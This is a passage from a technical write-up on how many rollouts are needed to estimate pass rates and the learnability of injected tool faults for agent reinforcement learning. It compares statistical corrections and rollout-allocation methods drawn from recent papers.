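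Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't represent the typical task. Across the four models they ran repeatedly, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt. They interpret Doubao's steady score of 0.10 as a sign of deterministic failure, but a model that did well one time in three would still do badly on all three attempts about 30% of the time.

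Partial credit can reduce the noise. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average μ, their variance is at most μ(1 − μ), and it reaches that maximum only when every score is 0 or 1. Without partial credit, nearly every training group on SaaS-Bench would contain only failures, because no model fully completed more than 3.8% of the tasks.

### From pass rates to learnability

The obvious way to estimate learnability is to put the estimated pass rate into the formula and compute $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$. On average this is too low. The expected value of $\hat{p}^2$ is $p^2$ plus the variance of the estimate, $p(1-p)/n$, so

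$$E[\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})] = p - p^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,p(1-p)$$

With two rollouts the estimate averages half the true value, and with eight it averages seven eighths. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes the bias and gives

$$\hat{L} = \frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

If every fault gets the same number of rollouts, the correction multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. The correction matters when faults get different numbers of rollouts, as they do under the uneven allocation that the next section covers. If two faults both have a pass rate of 0.5 but one gets two rollouts and the other gets 16, their uncorrected scores will average 0.125 and 0.234. A trainer would wrongly favour the fault with more rollouts.

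The corrected score is right on average, but any single score can be far from the true value. Four successes in eight rollouts give a score of 0.286, which is above the highest possible learnability. With eight rollouts, only five scores are possible (0, 0.125, 0.214, 0.268 and 0.286), so any ranking of 500 faults will be mostly ties.

The score is zero whenever all $n$ rollouts have the same outcome, which happens with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$. This is the formula given earlier for the chance of a wasted training group, and it also gives the chance that a useful fault looks useless during scoring.

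| Pass rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

If an agent recovers from a fault 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that it never recovers in eight rollouts. A trainer would need 29 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one recovery.

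Alternatively, a fault can be scored by the expected value of p(1 − p) under the posterior. For a Beta posterior with parameters A and B, this is AB/((A + B)(A + B + 1)). Starting from a uniform prior, eight failures in eight rollouts give 0.082, and four successes and four failures give 0.227. The fault with no successes keeps a moderate score because the agent may sometimes be able to recover. But most of that 0.082 comes from the prior, and if a large share of the candidate faults are impossible to recover from, a uniform prior scores them too high.

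### Picking a few good faults from many poor ones

Scoring errors matter more when good faults are rare. Suppose a trainer has 200 candidate faults. The agent succeeds half the time on 20 of them and 95% of the time on the other 180. The trainer doesn't know which are which, so she runs each fault n times and keeps those whose rollouts split evenly between success and failure.

With two rollouts, a good fault splits evenly half the time and a poor one 9.5% of the time. Poor faults are nine times as common, so on average she keeps 10 good faults and 17.1 poor ones, which means 63% of the faults she keeps are poor. The first three rows of the table apply this rule with increasing n, and the last two relax it.

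| Rollouts | Successes needed to keep a fault | Good faults kept (of 20) | Poor faults kept (of 180) | Share of choices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 63% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 25% |
| 8 | 4 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 8 | 3 to 5 | 14.2 | 1.0 | 7% |
| 8 | 2 to 6 | 18.6 | 10.3 | 36% |

With eight rollouts, the strict rule leads to almost no wrong choices, but it rejects nearly three quarters of the good faults, because a fault with a 50% success rate produces exactly four successes only 27% of the time. Accepting three to five successes recovers most of the good faults with a modest increase in wrong choices. Accepting two to six finds nearly all of them but lets in so many poor faults that more than a third of the choices are wrong again.

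The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Choosing a fault with a pass rate of 0.95 wastes about two thirds of the training groups run on it, while rejecting a good fault does no harm if there are plenty of others. Many real candidates will fall between 0.5 and 0.95, with pass rates of 0.8 or 0.9. These are easier to mistake for 0.5 than a fault at 0.95 is, but training on them is less wasteful.

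### Why the top scores are too high

When a trainer ranks faults by estimated learnability, the scores at the top of the list are usually overestimates. A fault can rank highly because its learnability is high or because its rollouts happened to overstate it, and choosing the highest scores favours both.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 500 faults have a pass rate of 0.9 and therefore a learnability of 0.09. After eight rollouts on each fault, the agent will have failed at least three times on about 19 of them by chance. Those 19 will have an average score of 0.27, three times the true value, and the trainer will believe she has found 19 unusually informative faults when all 500 are equally informative. The n/(n − 1) correction doesn't help, because it makes each score right on average over all possible rollouts, while these 19 scores are the ones that happened to come out high.

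Fresh rollouts remove the bias. If the trainer runs the 19 chosen faults eight more times and computes the score from the new rollouts alone, the average falls back to about 0.09, because luck in the first round has no influence on the second. This adds only 152 episodes to the original 4,000. Pooling the two rounds instead would retain about half of the error in the pass rates. If the trainer then picks the best few of the 19 by their new scores, those scores will be too high for the same reason.

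Group-relative training often provides fresh rollouts without extra sampling. If the agent trains on a chosen fault with a newly generated group, that group gives an unbiased estimate of the current pass rate. The scoring rollouts can still serve as training data, but the trainer shouldn't use their success rate to measure how hard the fault is.

A good prior also reduces the optimism and needs no new episodes. In the example, the average pass rate over all 500 faults is 0.9. A prior of Beta(9, 1) has that mean and counts as much as ten rollouts. For a fault with five successes in eight, it raises the estimated pass rate from 0.63 to 0.78. The expected learnability is then 0.16, compared with a corrected score of 0.27 without the prior, which closes more than half of the gap to 0.09. The right weight for the prior depends on how much the faults' true pass rates differ, which the trainer also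 has to estimate.

Measurements on real agents show how easy it is to overestimate those differences. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of multi-step research questions at three levels of difficulty, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of looking up and combining facts. They divided the variation in results into a between-task part $\sigma_b^2$, which arises because some questions are harder than others, and a within-task part $\sigma_w^2$, which arises because the agent is inconsistent on the same question. The *intraclass correlation* is the between-task share:

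$$ICC = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

For GPT-4o with web search on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, this share was 0.43 with two trials per question, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with all 64. Most of the variation therefore came from inconsistency between trials of the same question, and small samples made the questions look more different from one another than they were. This is expected, because $\sigma_b^2$ was estimated from the spread of the observed averages, and with T trials each, that spread includes noise of $\sigma_w^2/T$. Noise would exaggerate the differences among 500 scored faults in the same way.

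The intraclass correlation settled after 8 to 16 trials per question on the two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest. These numbers can sometimes guide sample size, but the intraclass correlation is a property of the whole question set. Estimating one question's pass rate to within a few points takes far more trials.

### Discarding, ranking and measuring

The number of rollouts a fault needs depends on what the trainer will use the result for. Discarding useless faults takes the fewest. With eight rollouts, the trainer will almost never discard a fault with a pass rate of 0.5, and will discard one with a pass rate of 0.01 about nine times in ten. Separating hopeless faults from rarely recovered ones takes either several times as many rollouts or a witness that completes the task.

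Ranking the remaining faults is much harder. Suppose two faults have true pass rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and the trainer prefers the one whose estimated pass rate is closer to 0.5. With eight rollouts of each, she ranks them correctly 54% of the time and incorrectly 21% of the time, and they tie otherwise.

In the GenEnv paper, Guo and colleagues prove a bound on such errors. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the distances of the two true pass rates from the target, with $\Delta_1$ the smaller, and let n be the number of rollouts per task. Counting ties as errors,

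$$P(\text{wrong order}) \le 4\exp\left(-\tfrac{2}{9}(\Delta_2 - \Delta_1)^2\, n\right)$$

For a gap of 0.2, such as between 0.5 and 0.3, the right-hand side falls to 5% at n = 493. Taken literally, that would mean 493 rollouts for each of the two faults. Below about 156 rollouts, the bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit the probability.

A normal approximation for these two pass rates puts the real requirement at about 50 rollouts each, roughly a tenth of what the bound gives. The bound is loose for three reasons. First, the proof requires both estimates to be off by less than a third of the gap between the true pass rates, but half the gap is enough to keep the order right and would cut the requirement from 493 to about 220. Second, the proof counts every large error as a ranking mistake, including errors that push the two estimates further apart. Third, it uses Hoeffding's inequality,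 which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 and so gives a cautious limit on the chance of a large error in each estimate.

Guo and colleagues use the theorem to show that ranking errors vanish as rollouts accumulate. Its looseness doesn't matter for that purpose, but it makes the theorem unsuitable for choosing a sample size. Even the realistic figure of 50 rises quickly as the faults get closer, because the number of rollouts grows with the inverse square of the gap. Separating pass rates of 0.5 and 0.4 takes nearly 200 rollouts per fault, and knowing which fault is more learnable would hardly be useful, since their learnabilities are 0.25 and 0.24.

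Measuring a fault effect takes two pass rates, each with its own error. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time without the fault and 60% with it. The usual standard for a test is that it should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when there is no effect, and should detect a real effect of the stated size 80% of the time (its *power*). The number of rollouts needed on each side is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

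where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the clean and faulty pass rates, and the two z-values, 1.96 and 0.84, come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. For this example n is 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 rollouts with the fault and 80 without. Bjarnason and colleagues derive the same formula for comparing two agents on a benchmark.

With eight rollouts with the fault and eight without, the standard error of the difference is 0.22, slightly larger than the effect, and the power is about 14%. A fault that lowers the pass rate from 0.8 to 0.7 would need about 290 rollouts of each kind. Very destructive faults need only a handful, but if an agent passes eight clean runs and fails eight faulty ones, the trainer already knows that the fault affected it.

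The table applies these figures to the 500 faults. The last row again spreads the faults over 50 tasks, so ten faults share each set of 80 clean rollouts.

| Goal | Rollouts per fault | Episodes for 500 faults | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard faults the agent nearly always passes or fails | 8 | 4,000 | 1.7 |
| Rank faults at 0.5 above faults at 0.3 | 50 | 25,000 | 10.7 |
| Detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 | 80, plus the clean runs | 44,000 | 18.7 |

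Sharing a task's clean runs among its ten faults saves many rollouts, but if those runs happen to go badly, all ten faults will look milder than they are. With 500 tests at the 5% level, about 25 faults would appear to have an effect even if none did.

### Faults that never trigger

These figures count only rollouts in which the agent encounters the fault. Often it doesn't, because the fault occurs at random or affects a tool that the agent never calls. If the fault triggers in a share t of rollouts, only about tn of n rollouts provide any information about how the agent copes with it.

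*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two models on 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In these tests, each tool call had a 17.5% chance of failing. The agents made about 2 calls per scheduling task and 5 per travel task, so if calls fail independently, about two thirds of the scheduling episodes and a third of the travel episodes would have had no faults.

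Gupta ran two trials for each combination of task, agent and conditions, then pooled the results across tasks and agents to get 80 episodes per fault type. Agents failed one of the 80 episodes with timeouts (a 98.75% pass rate) and five of the 80 with rate limits (93.75%), and Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. If the two faults were equally harmful, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five.

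The paper also reports that a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while a more elaborate agent that reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it is suggestive at best. More trials would have taken little compute, because an episode averaged about 2,500 tokens.

When some rollouts never encounter the fault, both the useful sample and the measured effect shrink. A fault that lowers the pass rate from 0.8 to 0.6 when it occurs will lower the average only to 0.7 if it occurs in half the rollouts. Detecting that smaller drop takes 290 rollouts in each group, compared with 80 if the fault occurred in every rollout.

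Counting only the episodes in which the fault occurred can bias the estimate. If every call has the same chance of failing, longer episodes tend to have more faults, and an agent already in difficulty tends to make more calls. The episodes with faults would then have gone worse than average even without them. The comparison is fair if the fault always occurs at a fixed point, such as the third call to the payment service, and the trainer compares only episodes that reached that point, with and without the fault. Both sets of episodes run under identical conditions until then.

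Random triggering can also produce misleading learnability scores. Suppose an agent passes a task 95% of the time without a fault and 5% of the time with it, and the fault occurs in half of the rollouts. The overall pass rate is 0.5, so learnability is at its maximum. A group of eight rollouts will nearly always contain both successes and failures, but mostly because the fault occurred in only some of them. This is the same problem described earlier for groups that pool clean and faulty rollouts. It can be detected by recording whether the fault occurred in each rollout, but not from the pass rate alone.

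### Comparing clean and faulty runs of the same task

Much of the variation in agents' results comes from differences between tasks, which a trainer can remove by comparing results on clean and faulty versions of the same tasks. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Each task had 12 altered versions, each of which removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Because these faults are in what the agent reads at the outset, every rollout of an altered task contains the fault, though the agent may never use the altered part.

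Each model ran each version once. On Toolathlon, the benchmark with pass-or-fail scoring, the average score fell from 25.0% to 18.4%. Every model did worse on the altered tasks on both benchmarks, which makes the overall effect convincing. Results for individual models are much less reliable. For example, Hunyuan-3-High lost 48% of its clean score on Toolathlon, but that clean score was 16%, or four tasks out of 25.

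Running many tasks once each is a sensible way to estimate an average. With N tasks and T rollouts per task, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the overall average as

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NT}$$

If the total number of rollouts NT is fixed, only the first term can change, and it is smallest when N is as large as possible. In their example, where the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks with 4 rollouts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 rollouts each. A trainer who wants to know whether timeouts are harmful in general should therefore spread the rollouts over many tasks. To choose a training group, however, she needs information about a particular combination of task and fault, and spreading the rollouts gives her almost none.

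Pairing removes the differences between tasks but leaves the randomness of each rollout. Xu and colleagues compared each clean run with 12 altered ones, so a single lucky success on the clean task makes all 12 alterations look more harmful. Their finest-grained comparison covers edits to tool descriptions for one model, with 19 pairs for each type of edit. Rewriting a description lowered success by 21 percentage points, a net loss of four episodes, and removing a tool lowered it by 5 points, a net loss of one.

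Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for paired results like these. It ignores the pairs in which both runs had the same outcome and looks only at the rest. If $n_{10}$ pairs went from success to failure and $n_{01}$ went the other way, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01} - n_{10}| - 1)^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Four losses and no gains give 2.25, so even the larger of the two effects could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues themselves describe these comparisons as descriptive.

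The same problem affects their closer study of failures. They examined all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on an altered version, and found that in 27 of them the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. But this selection also includes tasks on which the clean success was lucky. If the model's true clean pass rate on a task is 0.5, half of its failures on the altered version might have happened anyway. Repeating the clean runs would show how often the model fails without the alteration. For a single task, pairing one clean rollout with one faulty rollout has no statistical benefit unless both continue from the same saved state just before the fault. Otherwise, the two diverge within a few tokens and are effectively independent.

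## Can a fixed rollout budget be spread more cleverly across faults?

Giving each of 500 faults eight rollouts takes 4,000 episodes, and many faults don't need all eight. If an agent passes its first four runs under a fault, another four will probably confirm that the fault is nearly harmless. Those four episodes would be more useful on a fault that has produced two successes and two failures. *Sequential allocation* means running every fault a few times, dropping the ones that look useless, and using the remaining episodes on faults whose usefulness is still unclear.

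The savings depend on the mix of candidate faults. Suppose 250 of the 500 are nearly harmless (a pass rate of 0.95), 150 are unrecoverable, and 100 are useful (a pass rate of 0.5). These numbers are invented, and a real set would include many faults in between.

### Dropping faults after four rollouts

A simple elimination rule has two rounds. In the first, the trainer runs every fault four times and drops those whose four rollouts all ended the same way. In the second, she runs each remaining fault four more times and keeps those with three to five successes in all eight rollouts.

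The first round takes 2,000 episodes. It removes all the unrecoverable faults, about 204 of the 250 harmless ones and, by chance, 12 or 13 of the useful ones. About 134 faults survive, so the second round takes about 535 episodes.

| Rule | Episodes | Useful faults kept (of 100) | Poor faults kept (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts for every fault | 4,000 | 71 | 1.4 |
| Four, then four more for survivors | 2,535 | 67 | 1.3 |

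The rule saves 37% of the episodes, or about 0.6 billion tokens at the earlier rate, and loses four useful faults. The trainer could instead run all 4,000 episodes and give each surviving fault about 19 rollouts in total. That would cut the standard error for a fault at 0.5 from 0.18 to 0.11.

Four identical results are weak evidence on their own. Starting from a uniform prior, if all four runs on a fault fail, there is still a 33% chance that its pass rate is above 0.2. Getting that chance below 5% takes 13 straight failures, which is more runs than the uniform scheme gives each fault. Stopping after four failures is reasonable here only because so many of the candidates are useless. Among the faults where all four runs fail, 150 are unrecoverable and about six are useful.

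The rule would do worse on a mix with more rarely recovered faults, because it drops 41% of faults with a pass rate of 0.2 and 81% of those with a pass rate of 0.05. To keep more of these faults, a trainer could drop a fault after four successes but give it more attempts after four failures.

### Thompson sampling

Unlike an elimination rule, Thompson sampling never drops a fault permanently. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments. The trainer keeps a Beta distribution for each fault's pass rate, as in the previous section. To choose what to run next, she draws one random pass rate p from each distribution, computes p(1 − p), and runs the faults with the highest values. She then updates the distributions of the faults she ran and draws again.

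A fault gets another rollout when its draw is near 0.5. The table shows how often a draw falls between 0.4 and 0.6 when the starting prior is uniform.

| Results so far | Chance of a draw between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|
| No rollouts | 20% |
| 2 successes in 4 | 37% |
| 1 or 3 successes in 4 | 25% |
| 0 or 4 successes in 4 | 7% |
| 0 or 8 successes in 8 | 1% |

If the trainer again begins with four rollouts per fault, on average 63 of the next 500 draws will fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and she runs those faults once each. Useful faults get about 27 of these 63 episodes, or 43%, compared with 65% in the second round of the elimination rule. The 366 faults with four identical results each have only a small chance of being chosen, but together they take about 25 episodes. Only about one of those goes to a useful fault whose first four results matched by chance.

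Thompson sampling has no stopping point, so the trainer sets the total. Stopping at the elimination rule's 2,535 episodes allows eight or nine batches of this size. In this example, the elimination rule uses its second round better. Thompson sampling would improve with a prior that reflected how many candidates are useless, and it is safer when rarely recovered faults matter. It is also a natural choice if every rollout is also used for training, because it concentrates on faults that look useful while still learning which ones are.

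### Neyman's rule

Most research on uneven allocation for language models has a different goal. It takes the training tasks as given and asks how many rollouts each should get so that the weight update is as precise as possible. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?*, derive the answer as follows. Task i gets $n_i$ rollouts, and each rollout gives an estimate of that task's gradient with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Averaging $n_i$ of them leaves a variance of $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. The aim is to minimise the total variance over N tasks with a budget of B rollouts:

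$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i = B$$

At the optimum, moving one rollout from any task to any other must bring no gain, so $\sigma_i^2/n_i^2$ must be the same for every task. That makes $n_i$ proportional to $\sigma_i$:

$$n_i^* = B\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

Statisticians call this Neyman's rule, after Jerzy Neyman, who used it to divide a survey's sample among groups of people. It also applies to pass rates, where $\sigma_i$ is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. With 16 rollouts for two faults with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.95, the rule gives about 11 to the first and 5 to the second, and the total variance is 13% lower than with eight each. For the invented mix of 500 faults, the rule would lower the total variance by 41%, but the trainer would have to know the pass rates in advance.

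Fang and colleagues estimate p(1 − p) from each problem's successes and failures so far in training, using the same unbiased formula as in the previous section. They then allocate rollouts in proportion to p(1 − p) instead of its square root, which removes the benefit they derived. If $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to p(1 − p), their allocation makes $n_i$ proportional to $\sigma_i^2$. Every term $\sigma_i^2/n_i$ then equals $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 / B$, so the total is $N\sum_k \sigma_k^2/B$, the same as under equal allocation. In the two-fault example, the split becomes roughly 13 and 3, and the 13% gain disappears.

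They defend the substitution by arguing that problems near a 50% pass rate also tend to produce more varied text, which raises $\sigma_i$ further. They also keep every problem between 8 and 24 rollouts, which moves the allocation closer to equal shares and may restore some of the gain. A second difficulty is that they assume the gradient's variance rises with p(1 − p) even under GRPO, although GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which should remove much of that dependence, as explained earlier.

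The method still helped in practice. Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with an average of 16 rollouts each. The full method, which also changes how much individual tokens count, averaged 41.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.9% when every problem got 16 rollouts. Uneven allocation alone raised plain GRPO from 37.2% to 38.4%. Lower gradient noise is a doubtful explanation for these gains. They may instead have come from giving extra rollouts to problems where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which gave it more of both to compare.

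### Predicting pass rates from similar prompts

Neyman's rule requires knowing the pass rate before running the rollouts that would measure it. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents VIP, a method that predicts the pass rate from earlier results on similar prompts. VIP first converts each prompt's text into a list of 384 numbers, so that prompts with similar wording have similar lists. It then fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which nearby points have correlated values. If the current agent does unexpectedly badly on one prompt, the model lowers its predictions for nearby prompts, with larger reductions for closer ones.

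The second stage turns the predictions into rollout counts. Nguyen and colleagues analyse two variants of group-relative training that don't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids the difficulty with GRPO. For one of them, RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, they derive a variance proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1). Minimising the total for a fixed budget gives

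$$n_q = 1 + \sqrt{a_q/\lambda}$$

where $a_q$ is proportional to the predicted p(1 − p). The number λ acts as a price per rollout, and the algorithm adjusts it until the counts add up to the budget. Each count must also stay between a minimum, which is at least 3, and a maximum. The algorithm rounds the counts down and hands out the leftover rollouts one at a time, each to the prompt where it reduces the variance most. Apart from the extra rollout, this is Neyman's rule with the square root in place.

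Under RLOO, with an average of eight rollouts per prompt, VIP raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 3.4% to 9.7%. Other results were mixed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of 2025 AIME problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 45% to 34%. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so swings of this size are not surprising.

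Nguyen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining several facts, exact-match accuracy rose from 20.0% to 23.2% (four more questions) with one training algorithm and from 10.4% to 17.6% (nine more) with the other.

One could apply the same method to faults by describing each in a sentence that names the tool, the failure and the task. However, the Gaussian process would need to account for noise in the measured success rates. VIP's update treats the success rate measured on a prompt as exact, using it to replace the old estimate and adjust the estimates for similar prompts. With eight rollouts, the standard error of that rate can be as large as 0.18, so the update would spread sampling noise to the estimates for similar faults.

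### Budgeting by difficulty group

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, set rollout counts for groups of prompts instead of individual prompts. They track how often each prompt is solved at least once in eight attempts and sort prompts into bins by that rate. A prompt changes bins only when its rate crosses the boundary by a margin, so noise doesn't move it back and forth.

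They prove that the best number of rollouts for a bin is proportional to the square root of its gradient variance, which is Neyman's rule again. But they choose each bin's count with a bandit algorithm (one that learns by trial and error which option works best) instead of calculating it from that formula. A penalty per rollout rises when the average goes over budget and falls when it goes under. The average is four rollouts per prompt.

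On mathematics problems, this raised the share of test questions solved at least once in eight attempts from 50.7% to 56.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 62.3% for one with 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.8% for one with 8 billion. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. Panaganti and colleagues also estimated from their logs that uneven allocation lowered the standard error of the training signal by 23 to 37%.

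The bins are a poor fit for choosing faults. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.25 has a 90% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, so if bins are a tenth wide, the top one holds all pass rates from 0.25 to 1. A fault the agent survives half the time would share that bin with one it always survives.

### Choosing one rollout at a time

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to the sequential rules at the start of this section. The method, AdaRoll-GRPO, starts with a uniform Beta prior for each question. It generates one rollout, updates the belief about that question, and picks the question for the next rollout, repeating until the batch has used its budget.

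The best choice at each step can be found by working backwards from the end. Suppose the aim is to solve as many questions as possible at least once, and one rollout remains. Three rollouts have failed on question A and one on question B, so the questions' expected pass rates are 1/5 and 1/3, and the last rollout should go to B. Once the best last choice is known for every possible set of results, the same reasoning gives the best second-to-last choice, and so on back to the start. This calculation happens once, before training, and produces a table of the best choices to look up during training.

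With B questions and N rollouts, the table has on the order of $N^{2B}$ possible states. In the example configuration, each table covers four questions and 16 rollouts. For 500 faults and 4,000 rollouts, the number of states would have about 3,600 digits, so a trainer would need an approximation such as Thompson sampling.

Moradi Kalarde and colleagues' comparison of six objectives is more useful for faults. The objectives led to very different allocations. When the objective was the total squared advantage, one question that the model solved about a third of the time got 32 rollouts, when the average was eight. When it was the lowest squared advantage of any question, the same question got fewer than eight. Maximising the lowest reward variance in the batch sent many extra rollouts to questions the model had always answered correctly, in case more attempts produced a failure. That is nearly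 the reverse of Neyman's rule, yet it had the best overall results, coming first in 6 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset. With this objective, uneven allocation beat equal allocation in all 42 comparisons across three training algorithms. But they chose the objective by its accuracy on the test sets, so the gains are probably slightly overstated.

The table below summarises the tests of the four methods.

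| Source | Training tasks | Models (billions of parameters) | Average rollouts per prompt | Example of the gain over equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Mathematics | 1.5, 7 and 14 | 16 | 39.9% to 41.6% over six benchmarks (7 billion) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mathematics; questions with a search tool | 1.5, 3 and 7 | 8 or 16 | 20.0% to 23.2% on Bamboogle (3 billion) |
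| Panaganti and colleagues | Mathematics | 1.7, 4 and 8 | 4 | 62.0% to 67.8% solved within eight attempts (8 billion) |
| Moradi Kalarde and colleagues | Mathematics, logic, common sense | 1.5, 3, 4 and 8 | 8 | 42.6% to 48.6% on MATH (8 billion) |

Only the search-tool experiment involved anything like an agent. The others used single-turn reasoning, and none of the four papers tested tool faults or episodes with dozens of calls.

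### Reducing noise or finding the best faults

Neyman's rule is the right way to allocate rollouts once a trainer has decided which faults to train on. A trainer who is still choosing needs a different allocation, because the faults that add the most noise to the update are often not the ones the trainer is unsure about.

Suppose the goal is to keep every fault with a pass rate below 0.85. The chance of wrongly keeping or dropping a fault is about the same for every fault if each gets a number of rollouts proportional to $p(1-p)/(p - 0.85)^2$, where $p$ is its pass rate. The table shows how each rule divides 60 rollouts among three faults.

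| Pass rate | Rollouts to reduce total noise | Rollouts to decide which faults to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 26 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 23 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 11 |

Neyman's rule gives the fault at 0.5 the most rollouts, while the other rule gives it the fewest, because five are usually enough to show that it belongs below the cutoff. However, the second rule would spend almost the entire budget on a fault at 0.84, even though it hardly matters whether that fault is kept or dropped. The trainer should therefore limit the rollouts per fault and accept either decision when a fault reaches the limit.

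Neither rule accounts for whether training on a fault helps with the failures the agent will meet in use. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in mathematics, where training problems can differ from test problems in topic and difficulty. Its method measures how closely each training problem's gradient agrees with the gradient that would improve results on a small set of target problems, and samples the more helpful problems more often. Problems with a stronger influence on those choices, in either direction, also get more rollouts. For tool faults, the target set could be a few dozen tasks with failures recorded from real use. A fault at 0.5 on a tool that never breaks in real use would then get little of the budget.

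### Pooling results across similar faults

A timeout on one search tool probably affects an agent much as a timeout on another does. If the trainer sorts the 500 faults into 50 groups of ten by tool, type of failure or point in the episode, eight rollouts per group take 400 episodes, compared with 4,000 for eight per fault. The trainer can then examine the promising groups more closely.

A group's average can hide an exception. Suppose that nine of ten timeouts have a pass rate of 0.9 because the agent can simply retry. The tenth affects a payment tool, where a retry may charge the customer twice, and has a pass rate of 0.4. Four rollouts of each fault are enough to estimate the group's average of 0.85 to within about 5 percentage points, but that average makes the group look nearly harmless even though it contains the most useful fault of the ten. Such an exception can result from a difference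 as small as the missing cue in the earlier study of silent write failures.

A compromise is to use the group's average as a prior for each fault's pass rate instead of as the estimate itself. A prior of Beta(8.5, 1.5) has a mean of 0.85 and counts as much as ten rollouts. If the payment timeout succeeds in two of its four rollouts, its estimated pass rate becomes 0.75, which is well below the rest of the group but still far above the true 0.4. An ordinary fault with a true pass rate of 0.9 can also score this low by chance. It has two or fewer successes in four rollouts about 5% of the time, so there is a 38% chance that at least one of the nine ordinary faults will do so. The trainer can distinguish hard faults from unlucky ones only by running the outliers again, which takes few episodes because there are few outliers.

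### Measurements that training already produces

Every group of training rollouts also measures a pass rate. The Bench2Robust training run described earlier would include about 22,500 faulty episodes if it ran to completion, more than five times as many as one scoring pass over 500 faults. That is about 45 episodes per fault if they are spread evenly, though they would cover many tasks and versions of the policy. Fang and colleagues use training rollouts this way, adding each new group's successes and failures to a running total. Because the total never discards old results, it lags behind an improving agent, a problem discussed in a later section.

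Zhang and colleagues keep an even simpler record, the number z of a problem's most recent groups in a row in which every rollout got the same reward. They multiply the problem's priority for extra rollouts by $p_e^z$, where $p_e$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The count is quite reliable with groups of eight, because a fault with a success rate of 0.2 produces two such groups in a row only about 3% of the time.

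Training produces measurements only for the faults the curriculum selects. If the trainer drops a fault because the agent always fails under it, she gets no new rollouts to show when the agent has become good enough to recover. She therefore has to reserve part of the budget for dropped faults. The eight-rollout minimum in Fang and colleagues' method doesn't do this, because it applies only to problems already in the training batch.

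How training chooses rollouts can also distort the estimates. Suppose a trainer runs a fault only until the agent first recovers. If the true pass rate is 0.1, the observed share of successes will average about 0.26, because a success on the first or second attempt ends the sampling early. The Beta posterior needs no correction for the stopping rule, so it is a better basis for comparing faults whose rollout counts differ because of that rule.

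### Long episodes have to run in batches

Sequential rules work best when each result arrives before the next decision. At a little over five minutes per software-engineering episode, the elimination rule's 2,535 episodes would take about nine days to run one after another, but about 28 hours to run in parallel on a server with eight chips. The trainer therefore has to start many episodes before she knows how the previous ones ended.

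The elimination rule pauses only once, between its two rounds. More rounds would save more episodes, but in each round some chips would sit idle until the slowest episodes finished. Thompson sampling also works in batches, because each fault gets its own random draw, so a batch covers many faults. A rule that always picks the best next rollout, as AdaRoll-GRPO does, would need modification to avoid filling a batch with copies of the same choice.

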